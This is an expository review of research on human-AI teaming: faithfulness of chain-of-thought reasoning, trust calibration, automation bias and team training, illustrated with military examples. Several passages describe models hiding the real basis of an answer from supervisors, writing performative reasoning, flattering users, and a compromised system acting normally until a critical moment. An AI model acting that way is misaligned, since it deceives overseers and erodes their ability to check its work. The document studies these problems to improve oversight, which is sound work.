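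Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that warns models against giving reasons that played no real part in their answer and against leaving out reasons that did. A plausible explanation can do both. For example, a user asks a model to choose between two supply routes and mentions that the colonel prefers the northern one. The model recommends the northern route, citing fuel and weather, but would have chosen the southern one without the remark about the colonel.

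There are three common ways to test for this:

- **Adding a hint.** Researchers put a hint about the answer in the question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint but its reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that mattered.
- **Editing the reasoning.** Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step.
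- **Changing the stated reason.** *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors the model called decisive. If the model says it chose the northern route for its fuel depots, removing the depots should change its answer.

Models often fail the first test. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 in which models frequently used a hint without mentioning it. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that the reasoning can be "performative", with a model continuing to write long after it has settled on an answer. The supervisor then reads text that looks like deliberation but was written after the model had decided.

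Other results are more favorable. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without that training. But the comparison used only one kind of hint, and all three models are now old. Two 2025 studies, also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Position* proposes that developers also use the third test as a training goal by rewarding models whose behavior matches their stated reasons.

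These findings are reasonably consistent. A model that must work through a 12-step refueling schedule has to write out much of the calculation, so a supervisor can learn something by reading it. But a bias toward the colonel's preference requires no written steps, so the text can easily omit it. This is a serious limitation because a hidden bias is one of the things a supervisor would most want an explanation to reveal.

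The three tests don't measure whether a model's reasoning helps people catch errors. They compare the model's text with its behavior, without requiring anyone to use the text to make a decision. Faithful reasoning could still be of little help. In the 2024 experiment, the transparent display faithfully showed the software's faulty calculations, but the students rejected no more of its bad advice. Unfaithful reasoning could occasionally help if the reader recognized a false statement in it. A direct test would follow Mercado and colleagues' design, giving some users only the model's answers and others the reasoning as well, then counting how many wrong answers each group rejected.

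Language models may also make the committee's concern about trust more pressing. They can write like a pilot, a doctor or a staff officer on request, so they can gain analogic trust even when their reasoning is unsound.

Display transparency is easier to provide for language-model agents, at least for what they have already done. The software that runs an agent can record every file it opens and every command it issues, without relying on the model's account. The agent's next steps are less certain because they usually come from a plan the model wrote. But a supervisor can compare the plan with the record as the work proceeds, which is much easier than checking whether the model's stated reasons were real.

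## Trust calibration and its limits

A supervisor who can see what an AI system is doing still has to decide how far to rely on it. Lee and See's 2004 review of research on that decision, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The National Academies committee uses this definition. It argues that calibrating trust, or matching it to what a system can do, is not enough to make a human-AI team perform well.

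### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. The refueling officer may trust her planning software and still choose a refueling area by hand because entering the data would take too long. Or she may doubt the software and use it anyway because she is busy with other problems. Researchers who count how often people follow a system's advice are therefore measuring reliance, which only partly reflects trust.

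Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust is trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call this "distrust", which the committee uses to mean something else.

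Trust that is well calibrated on average can also be badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the refueling software picks a good area 95 percent of the time in clear weather but only 35 percent of the time in storms, and a quarter of missions meet storms. Overall, it is right 80 percent of the time. An officer who always trusts it at 80 percent is well calibrated on average, but she trusts it slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in storms. Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust follows a particular function of the system, or its capability at a particular moment, rather than the whole system.

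### How people come to trust a system

Explanations influence trust through analytic, analogic and affective routes, and so does everything else a person learns about a system, including its record and reputation. According to Lee and See, feelings influence analysis more than the reverse.

Reputation can change behavior even when it is wrong. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after repeated false alarms. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this slowdown. A squadron's opinion of new software could likewise influence a newcomer who has never used it.

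An air force could not solve the problem just by choosing skeptical operators. In a 1993 study that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust as a system's capability changes, but say this needs more research.

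### Why knowing the average is not enough

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. For each question, the person can give either their own answer or the system's. The best possible score depends on how many questions they both get wrong.

| Where they fail | Score if the person knows only the AI's average accuracy | Score if the person always knows which answer is right |
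|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 questions | 80 | 80 |
| Independently of each other | About 80 | About 96 |
| On different questions | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If they fail on the same 20, the person can't score above 80, however they use the AI's answers. If they fail on different questions, one of them is always right, but the person can't tell which from the AI's average accuracy. The person would score 80 by always following the AI or always ignoring it, and would average 80 by tossing a coin whenever they disagree. To do better, the person has to recognize when the AI is wrong. Someone who recognized half of its 20 errors and otherwise followed it would score 90.

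The National Academies committee makes its point about shared errors by quoting a 2021 paper by two of its members, Erin Chiou and John Lee. They wrote that calibration does not matter when the performance of the person and the automation is highly correlated. The claim is right for the first row of the table, but the cases in the other two rows need better calibration, of the case-by-case kind that Lee and See described in 2004.

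### What the experiments found

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested case-by-case calibration with 72 people recruited online. The participants had to guess whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant did 40 cases in the following way:

1. The participant read eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and made a guess.
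2. Depending on the group, the participant then saw the AI's prediction, its confidence, both or neither.
3. The participant chose either their own guess or the AI's prediction as the final answer, and learned whether each was right.

Participants earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. Their own guesses were right 65 percent of the time, and the AI's predictions were right 75 percent of the time. Participants who saw the AI's confidence chose its predictions more often when that confidence was above 80 percent. Those who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. Showing confidence therefore improved trust calibration, but it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

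The likely reason is that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. The participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so even when a low score showed that the AI might be wrong, they had no better answer to choose. Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it directly. They also told half of the participants the person's marital status, which the AI did not have, but this made no significant difference. With only nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

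McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, reported a more encouraging result. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

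The committee quotes a passage in which Chiou and John Lee cite both experiments among "conflicting results" showing that calibration alone is not sufficient. McGuirl and Sarter's study fits that claim poorly, because calibration and performance improved together. Their pilots could also gain more from a warning, since they could watch how the aircraft responded and try something else. The third study cited, *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015), examined associations between calibration and performance, but associations cannot show whether improving people's calibration would make them perform better.

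Workload may matter too. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no overall benefit from confidence labels, but notes that participants in some of the more favorable studies had a second task. People with less time to check advice may depend more on a quick signal of its quality.

Reliance also depends on how confident people are in their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8 percent of the time, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy further. If the AI did about as well as its record suggested, they would have done much better by copying it. Each additional point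 of confidence in their own answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 percent.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes an experiment in which people matched faces with the help of a recognition system. More trust would have helped the participants. Those who trusted the system improved more than those who didn't, although they also appeared more likely to accept its errors. On average, neither group was as accurate as the system alone.

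People may also ignore information that should lower their trust. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could inspect roads for potholes themselves or leave the inspection to a drone. When the weather turned bad, an indicator showed a large drop in the drone's reliability, but participants who received no further prompts kept relying on the drone. Adaptive prompts improved participants' ability to tell potholes from sound road, most clearly when the prompts were verbal. Differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

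### Situations in which goals conflict

All of these experiments gave the person and the AI the same goal. The National Academies committee thinks researchers should question the assumption of a shared goal, because military units can have conflicting goals, especially when new information arrives quickly. It therefore recommends studying trust with "situation structures", an idea from social psychology that Chiou and John Lee applied to automation. A situation structure is usually a two-by-two table showing how the outcome for each party depends on both parties' choices.

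Suppose the refueling officer has a tanker for her fighters, and an AI agent manages another tanker for a reconnaissance unit. Each can keep its spare fuel or send it where it is most needed. The numbers in this invented example are missions completed out of ten, with the officer's unit listed first.

| | The AI agent shares | The AI agent keeps its fuel |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer shares** | 8 and 8 | 3 and 9 |
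| **The officer keeps her fuel** | 9 and 3 | 5 and 5 |

The officer's unit completes more missions if she keeps her fuel, whatever the agent does. But if both keep their fuel, each unit completes only five missions, when each could have completed eight. She needs to know whether the agent will accept a loss for its own unit to get a better joint result, and knowing how accurately it calculates fuel doesn't help her much with that. If the two deal with each other every day, her choice today may also affect what the agent does tomorrow.

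The committee calls this a problem of cooperation rather than coordination, which is about the timing or arrangement of joint decisions. If the two only had to send their aircraft to the same refueling area, a reliable message would be enough, because neither would have to give anything up.

A situation structure can also show when it makes sense to rely on an AI system that is worse than the person at a task. The officer may choose slightly better refueling areas than her software does, but the team may still gain overall if letting the software choose gives her time to find a second tanker.

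The tables are most useful for planning experiments, because a researcher can see whether two studies put people in the same kind of situation. In a real operation, someone would have to estimate the numbers, which would keep changing. A table for two parties also leaves out the other units competing for the same fuel. The committee acknowledges that pairs are a limited model and asks for research on larger networks.

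### Directability and responsivity

The committee wants AI systems to be directable as well as transparent. Directability is one teammate's ability to influence what another does. A transparent display might show the officer that the software will move the tanker in 15 minutes, while a directable system would let her delay the move until her last fighter had refueled. The software can also influence her, for example by prompting her to decide about the second tanker first.

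The committee thinks responsivity, or how well a system adapts to the person and the situation, may be a more useful concept than transparency for working with AI. That definition is vague, so in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee, both of Arizona State University, propose five preliminary criteria for measuring responsivity. The table applies these criteria to the refueling software.

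| Criterion | What the machine should do | The refueling software |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have what it needs for the task, and report promptly if it doesn't | It warns that its weather data have stopped arriving |
| Human-centered | Anticipate the person's needs and notice what they have missed | It repeats an important alert that the officer hasn't opened |
| Collaboration | Make the division of tasks clear and take suitable initiative | It drafts a new schedule and leaves the approval to her |
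| Contextualization | Follow changes in its surroundings and in itself | It recalculates when the storm turns |
| Prioritization | Put shared goals ahead of the person's local goals | It proposes giving her tanker to a unit that the commander needs more |

The last criterion can conflict with directability. If the officer orders the tanker to stay, a directable system should obey her, but one that puts the commander's goals first might not. The software could also be wrong about what the commander wants. The committee points out that people may distrust a well-performing AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have. If the software has information the officer lacks, she may have no way to tell a sensible sacrifice from a mistake.

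Chiou and Jessica Lee began with 15 issues that their project team thought could affect trust, then searched for studies that supported or contradicted them. They found 2,981 potentially relevant titles and prioritized 315. They report substantial support for all five criteria, though some of the underlying items were harder to support than others. The slides *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (2025) present MATRIX, a rating tool based on responsivity. The most important test is whether teams with highly rated systems do better work, because people could like a responsive system even if it gives bad advice.

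### Cooperation and distrust

Because reliance is a poor measure of trust when goals conflict, the National Academies committee proposes measuring cooperation as well. In the tanker example, a researcher could count how often the officer shares her fuel when sharing requires some sacrifice. The committee also describes "strain tests", in which one teammate sacrifices something to help another. Passing such a test is known to strengthen trust.

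This may not carry over well to software. Lee and See pointed out that automation has no intentions, only the purposes its designers gave it, and that trust between people depends partly on each knowing how the other sees them. They cite an experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some believed they were delegating to another person, but the same automatic controller always took over. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed person, but this made no difference when they knew they were delegating to a machine. An AI agent that gives up fuel may therefore not earn the trust that a human colleague would.

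The committee also wants researchers to measure distrust separately from trust instead of treating it as the low end of the same scale. It hypothesizes that active suspicion is a different state of mind from looking for reasons to trust. Suppose the officer has seen the software choose well 95 times out of 100 but hears that an enemy may have hacked it. She can still think highly of its ability while suspecting its next recommendation. More successes would correct undertrust but not necessarily remove this suspicion, because a careful attacker would let the software work normally until a critical mission.

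### The case for keeping calibration as the main aim

The committee's summary says that calibrating trust to promote reliance does not address cooperation or the relationships within a team. This is true, but in most systems researchers have tested, a person receives advice from an AI and makes a decision, so the main question there is still when to follow the advice.

Accidents are a practical reason to keep prioritizing trust calibration. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two serving US officers and a researcher, argue that armed forces risk repeating errors already seen in civilian life. They describe drivers who slept or looked at their phones while Tesla's Autopilot was on. They recommend monitoring operators as well as AI systems, training people in the limits of both, and introducing AI gradually.

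Their example of the Boeing 737 Max extends the argument beyond operators. Two of the aircraft crashed after flight-control software received false data from a sensor and repeatedly pushed them into dives. The pilots were fighting the software, so the deaths did not result from pilots trusting it too much. Christianson and colleagues blame Boeing for trusting the software and the regulator for trusting Boeing's certification of it. An air force has the same problem when it buys an AI system, because operators cannot make up for overtrust built into the design.

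Calibration can also cover more than accuracy. The committee's adopted definition of trust concerns whether an agent will help someone achieve their goals, and Lee and See include a system's purpose among the grounds for trusting it. The officer in the tanker example could therefore have well or badly calibrated trust in the agent's willingness to share. On this view, researchers can use situation structures to identify what people's trust should be calibrated to, and directability lets people redirect a system when their trust in it is low. Both are useful additions to calibration, but responsivity without calibration could lead people to trust a system more than they should.

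### Language models that agree or express doubt

Specificity is harder to achieve with a language model because it can do many jobs. The officer might use the same model to summarize a weather report, calculate fuel and recall a regulation. It could be excellent at one of these and poor at another while writing equally fluently about all three, so a single level of trust in the model would be misleading.

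Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. Flattery can make a team worse without changing the model's average accuracy. Return to the case in which the person and the AI each get 80 of 100 questions right but fail on different ones. They disagree on 40 questions, and each is right on 20 of those. Now suppose the user states an answer first, and the model adopts it in half of the cases in which they would have disagreed:

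| | Independent model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Questions on which both agree | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers on which both agree | 0 | 10 |
| Best possible team score | 100 | 90 |

The model drops 10 right answers in favor of the user's wrong ones and 10 wrong answers in favor of the user's right ones, so its score stays at 80. A user whose trust matched that score would have no reason to change it. But one in eight of the answers they agree on is now wrong, whereas before all of them were right. A simple precaution is for users to ask the model for its answer before sharing their own.

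Flattery also looks like responsivity because the model adapts to the person, but it fails to adapt to the situation. If users rated a system only on whether it suited their preferences, a flattering model could score highly.

Expressed doubt can help users decide which answers to check, but it has the same limits as any other sign of confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and expresses doubt about 30 of its answers. The user, who would also get 80 right, replaces those 30 with their own. If the model's doubts are unrelated to its errors, the team still scores about 80. If the doubtful answers include 15 of the model's 20 errors, and the user fails on different questions, the score rises to about 91. But if the user fails on the same questions as the model, the score stays at 80 even with these well-placed doubts. The model's doubt would then be useful mainly as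 a reason to look for another source of information.

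## Errors that people and AI systems make together

Organizations that doubt an AI system often have a person check its output. The National Academies committee argues that this check is weaker than it looks, because seeing the system's answer changes the person's judgment. The committee calls this human-AI team bias and distinguishes it from the separate biases of people and AI systems.

### Three kinds of bias

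A human decision bias is a systematic departure from what a fully rational person would choose. Examples include anchoring (staying too close to the first answer one hears), confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that one is right) and availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind). These shortcuts make decisions quicker and easier. According to the committee, nobody had yet shown that AI reduces such biases in complex real-world settings, though people often assume it will.

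Bias in an AI system is systematic error in its output. The National Academies committee describes three ways in which people introduce it:

1. They train the system on data that contain mistakes or don't represent the conditions of use. A system that learned one enemy's tactics would do badly against another enemy. Even standard datasets have errors: Northcutt and colleagues found that an average of 3.4 percent of the labels were wrong in ten commonly used ones.
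2. They choose the algorithm and its settings partly by personal judgment. A study that committee member Mary Cummings co-wrote counted at least ten subjective choices that could affect the quality of the result.
3. They misinterpret the output, which often consists of probabilities that even experts read badly.

The third item is arguably a human bias, since a person may misread correct output.

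Human-AI team bias occurs when an AI system's error pulls a person's judgment toward it. Suppose the refueling software is biased because it learned only from summer storms, and it underestimates a winter one. The officer might have noticed the danger if she had studied the weather map first. Instead, she first sees the software's proposed refueling area, looks for reasons to think it is safe and finds some. An unbiased system can also cause human-AI team bias, because a single random mistake could mislead her in the same way.

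The committee worries that an enemy could exploit this. Small changes to an image can fool a machine-learning system even though people still easily recognize what the image shows. A person who looked at the image before reading the system's label would therefore be a good defense against such an attack, but someone who had already read the label might be less effective.

### The arithmetic of independent checks

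The committee's strongest claim is that people do not provide independent checks on AI systems. A check is independent if the system's answer does not affect the checker's chance of making a mistake.

The number of AI errors that get past a checker is the number the system makes multiplied by the share of them that the checker accepts. The figures below are an invented example of 1,000 decisions.

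| | Errors by the AI | Share the checker accepts | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Checker who sees the advice first | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| The same checker with a better AI | 50 | 80% | 40 |

With an independent checker, 2 percent of decisions are wrong. If seeing the advice leads the checker to accept half the errors, 5 percent are wrong. In the last row, engineers have halved the AI's error rate, but the checker has come to trust it and looks less carefully, so the final error rate falls only from 5 to 4 percent.

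The National Academies committee describes the difference in terms from reliability engineering. Two components work in parallel if the system fails only when both fail, and in series if it fails when either one does. The committee writes that people and AI systems operate "in a serial manner", since people take in the AI's answer before they decide. This uses the term loosely. In a true series, an AI that is right 90 percent of the time and a person who is right 80 percent of the time would fail on 28 percent of decisions, because both would be right only 72 percent of the time. The influenced checker in the table does much better and catches half of the AI's errors.

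A person's errors and an AI's can also be correlated without either influencing the other, when both find the same cases hard. Changing when or how people see the AI's advice won't help with those cases.

### Flight planning

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the planning software:

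1. The pilot drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
2. The pilot could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
3. The computer also suggested a route automatically when it detected a problem.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the second, the computer's advice was good. It recommended flying north of a storm, where there were tailwinds. Flying south used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

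In the third case, the software's automatic advice was bad because it treated weather forecasts as certain. It recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that might have grown together, when a western route was better. Some pilots could set their own limits on turbulence and rain. The software gave them the western route if they allowed light turbulence and rain, but the eastern one if they allowed none.

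| Version of the software | Missed the better northern route in the second case | Chose the poor eastern route in the third case |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws routes | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Computer suggests on request | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer suggests automatically | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The evidence that good advice helped is statistically stronger than the evidence that bad advice hurt. Layton and colleagues report a significant difference among the groups in the second case. In the third, the gap between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives about a 30 percent probability of a gap at least that large if the software made no difference.

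The two kinds of mistake also differ in seriousness. Suppose the advice was good on 90 flights out of 100 and the differences in the table held. Automatic suggestions would prevent 36 slightly wasteful routes and cause three dangerous ones. An airline might reasonably reject automatic suggestions, even though they would reduce the total number of poor decisions.

The first case gives clearer evidence that suggestions influence people. Nine of the ten pilots in each group that could get suggestions took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose it, while six stayed farther away. All of these routes were acceptable. Pilots who drew a route leg by leg had to zoom in on the point where it passed the storm, which led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. The researchers had expected automatic advice to make pilots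 think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that this would matter in the first case. They admitted that they had made the same oversight as the pilots.

The pilots who accepted the bad advice had still thought about the problem. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out more than one type of route in detail, compared with five of those who drew their own and three of those who could ask for advice. Several considered the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterward that he preferred the western route.

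Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. Telling these pilots to consider alternatives would have helped little, because they already had. They needed to judge all the routes by the same standards.

### Icing, air traffic and helicopter routes

In a later experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested advice about what is wrong separately from advice about what to do. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display that showed where ice had formed, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had no aid. The location of the ice matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses.

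Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those without any aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who sees a wrong diagnosis can still compare it with how the aircraft is behaving before choosing a response, a step that is missing when the display gives a command.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with software that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The software improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without it. The National Academies committee says that controllers performed better on their own than with an imperfect system, which is too broad because the result concerns only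 that conflict.

Software can also mislead people by what it leaves out. The committee cites experiments by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens in which automation highlighted possible targets in a scene. People were more likely to choose a highlighted target even when it was the wrong one, and to miss targets that the automation had not highlighted.

The most recent of the committee's examples comes from helicopter navigation. The National Academies reference list gives a 2021 workshop paper by Daniel Friesen and colleagues, which seems to be an earlier account of work they published in full a year later. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared three displays with eight pilots, who had to reach a series of targets by short routes without entering bad weather:

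- A plain display showed the helicopter, the targets and the bad weather.
- An advisory display also recommended one route.
- A constraint-based display instead showed which routes were possible and left the choice to the pilot.

The software behind the advisory and constraint-based displays considered only routes with at most one turn between targets. The researchers deliberately included situations where the pilots had to find an option outside these limits. Pilots made the best choice in only 6 of 16 such situations with the advisory display, compared with 14 of 16 with each of the other two displays. Yet they preferred the advisory display, particularly in the situations where it led them to worse choices.

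This effect is larger than the one in the flight-planning experiment, though it comes from only eight people. The result also shows that operators' preferences are a poor guide to which design is safest.

Advice can also fail to help without doing obvious harm. The committee cites a 1995 study by Kibbe and McDowell in which image analysts received recommendations from a target-recognition system. The analysts and the system together rarely did better than either alone.

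### What "30–60%" measures

The National Academies committee writes that when AI systems are wrong, people are "much more likely (30–60%)" to make errors than when they receive no advice. It cites Layton and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder, and a 1999 study by Olson and Sarter, but doesn't explain the calculation or say which study each number comes from.

The figure cannot mean that errors become 1.3 to 1.6 times as common, because the flight-planning experiment found a larger increase. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, states that one design led four times as many of them to accept a poor plan.

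The lower number is more likely a difference in percentage points. In the third case, 10 percent of the pilots who drew their own routes chose the poor one, compared with 40 percent of those with automatic suggestions, a gap of 30 points. The lower number could also be the 30 percent who chose the poor route when they could ask for suggestions, but that figure doesn't compare them with people who had no advice. In the helicopter experiment, pilots missed the best choice in 10 of 16 situations with the advisory display and in 2 of 16 with the plain one, a gap of 50 points.

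Even on this reading, "30–60%" describes what happened in a few simulations, some of which researchers had designed to make the software fail. An air force could not use it to predict the error rate in a different job.

The committee writes that this effect "has also been called concept drift". In machine learning, however, that term normally means that the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers changes over time, so a model trained on old data becomes less accurate. For example, a spam filter becomes less accurate when spammers change their wording, even if nobody reads its decisions.

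### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for the person to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Giving advice only on request may not be enough, because someone who asks before working out an answer has nothing to compare the advice with. In the flight-planning experiment, three pilots chose the poor route when they could request suggestions, compared with four when suggestions appeared automatically.

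Deciding before seeing the computer's recommendation takes time, and people can still make mistakes. One pilot who drew his own route in the third case went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. Another chose the poor eastern route that the computer would have recommended, though he never saw the recommendation.

Someone also has to settle the disagreements between the person and the AI. Suppose the AI gets 10 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a person who decides first gets 20 percent of them wrong, independently of the AI.

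| | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 720 |
| AI right, person wrong | 180 |
| AI wrong, person right | 80 |
| Both wrong | 20 |

The independent checker achieves a 2 percent error rate only if someone settles all 260 disagreements correctly. The AI is right in 180 of them, or 69 percent, so a busy officer would be tempted to side with it every time. The error rate would then be 10 percent, the same as if she had not checked at all. If she always kept her own answer, it would be 20 percent. Deciding first helps a team find the cases that need a closer look, but the team still needs time and another source of information to resolve them correctly.

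If a language model tends to agree with its users, the person would also have to withhold their first answer until the model had given its own.

Another remedy is to show several options. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer display its best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. They did not test this, and they warned that people might fixate on the options shown and overlook a better one. Pilots would also lose some time when the computer's first choice was right.

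Constraint-based displays do not recommend anything. In the helicopter experiment, this prevented the harm that the advisory display caused. However, in situations outside the software's limits, pilots did equally well with the plain display, so the extra information did not measurably improve their choices. A constraint-based display also leaves all the work of choosing to the pilot, which may be why pilots liked it less.

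Status displays are a compromise because they help diagnose the problem but leave the response to the person. Sarter and Schroeder recommend considering them for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But a person needs time to turn a diagnosis into an action. A pilot who is about to stall may not have that time, and might be better off with a command that is usually right.

Engineers could also add a second automatic check. Layton and colleagues proposed software that would warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing storm, or would keep the computer from suggesting such a route. This could have worked in the Texas case, but only if the designers had realized that forecasts are uncertain. The original software failed because it ignored that uncertainty. An automatic check is most useful when it relies on different data or assumptions from the system it checks.

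The National Academies committee asks for research on AI that would predict a person's biases and adapt its responses to them. The refueling software might learn, for example, that the officer tends to underestimate storms after a week of good weather, and present its forecast more forcefully on such days. This could improve her decisions when the software is right, but she would be even less likely to notice when it is wrong, because it would have learned how to persuade her. The committee raises a similar difficulty when it asks how much control people should have over detecting AI bias if they are biased themselves.

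Organizations can also change their procedures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes from three case studies that organizations can reduce automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice too readily), but that mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress. It recommends that organizations review their policies regularly as the technology changes. A squadron that cannot have two people examine every plan could, for instance, ask a second planner to work out only the most dangerous missions, without seeing the software's advice.

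### When people reject good advice from language models

Human-AI team bias explains why people accept wrong advice. Results with language models show that people also reject correct advice, sometimes on a large scale. In Ethan Goh and colleagues' diagnostic study, physicians with access to GPT-4 did far worse than the model alone, so they were not relying on it too much.

The same thing happened in the 2026 experiment on calibrated reliance, in which people answered before they saw the AI's answer. They apparently kept many of their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Having people decide first can therefore make a team perform worse if it leaves them attached to their first answer.

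Anthropic's test of its coding agent had the opposite result, since most of the testers approved the dangerous command. The difference may arise because a physician can reach a diagnosis from the patient's case, whereas someone who approves an agent's commands one by one usually has no answer of their own to compare them with. The pilots who received automatic suggestions were in a similar position when they first saw the computer's route. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and stakes.

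The most informative trial would randomly give professionals right advice, wrong advice or none, and count both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject. If all the advice were wrong, participants who stubbornly rejected it would appear to be the best checkers. Researchers usually plant mistakes because a good model makes too few of its own during a trial. But planted mistakes may fall on easy cases that any attentive professional would get right, while a model's own mistakes are more likely to fall on cases that are also hard for the person checking them.

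## Training people to work with AI

Armed forces train crews together so that members learn each other's habits as well as their own jobs. The National Academies committee found decades of research on training teams of people, but no training material made for human-AI teams. It asked which of those methods would still work when one team member is an AI system.

### Three ways to train a team

The National Academies report reviews the three methods that appear most often in research on human teams. The refueling officer's crew could use any of them:

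- **Procedural training** repeats a standard task. The crew rehearses the steps for moving a tanker until everyone does them correctly and in order. This suits work in which departing from procedure is dangerous.
- **Cross-training** teaches members each other's jobs. The officer spends a day as the strike planner and learns why he needs the fighters' arrival time so early.
- **Perturbation training** deliberately disrupts the task so that the team learns to adapt. Halfway through an exercise, the instructor cuts the officer's link to the weather officer, and the crew has to find another way to get her the forecast.

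Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, compared perturbation training, cross-training and procedural training. Their 26 teams each flew nine simulated missions with an uncrewed aircraft, and three of the missions tested how well the team adapted to a new situation. Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others on two of these three. Cross-training increased members' shared knowledge of teamwork, and cross-trained teams had the highest average score on one test mission. Teams with procedural training adapted worst.

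The result suggests that practicing coordination under changed conditions prepares a team for surprises better than learning each other's jobs does. But the experiment had only eight or nine teams per method, all human, and its critical missions rewarded adaptation, so it doesn't show which method is best for routine work. The committee says more research is needed on when to train human-AI teams for variety and when to train them in standard procedures.

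Perturbation training should be the easiest of the three to extend to AI, because an instructor can disrupt the AI system itself. Cross-training works in only one direction with most software. The officer can choose refueling areas by hand for a day and learn what factors the software has to account for, but the software can't learn from doing her job unless its designers built it to.

### Faulty AI, expectations and updates

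The committee wants teams to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that they can keep working when the system fails. Ordinary practice may include too few failures. If the refueling software makes a serious mistake on one mission in 100, an officer who completes 50 practice missions has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing one.

An instructor could plant ten mistakes in those 50 missions. The officer would practice recovering from them, but she might also conclude that the software fails on one mission in five and distrust it in operations. Telling her the true failure rate would help, as would separating exercises on failure from exercises on normal use. Replaying the software's past failures would probably teach her more than invented ones, because she would see the conditions in which it actually fails.

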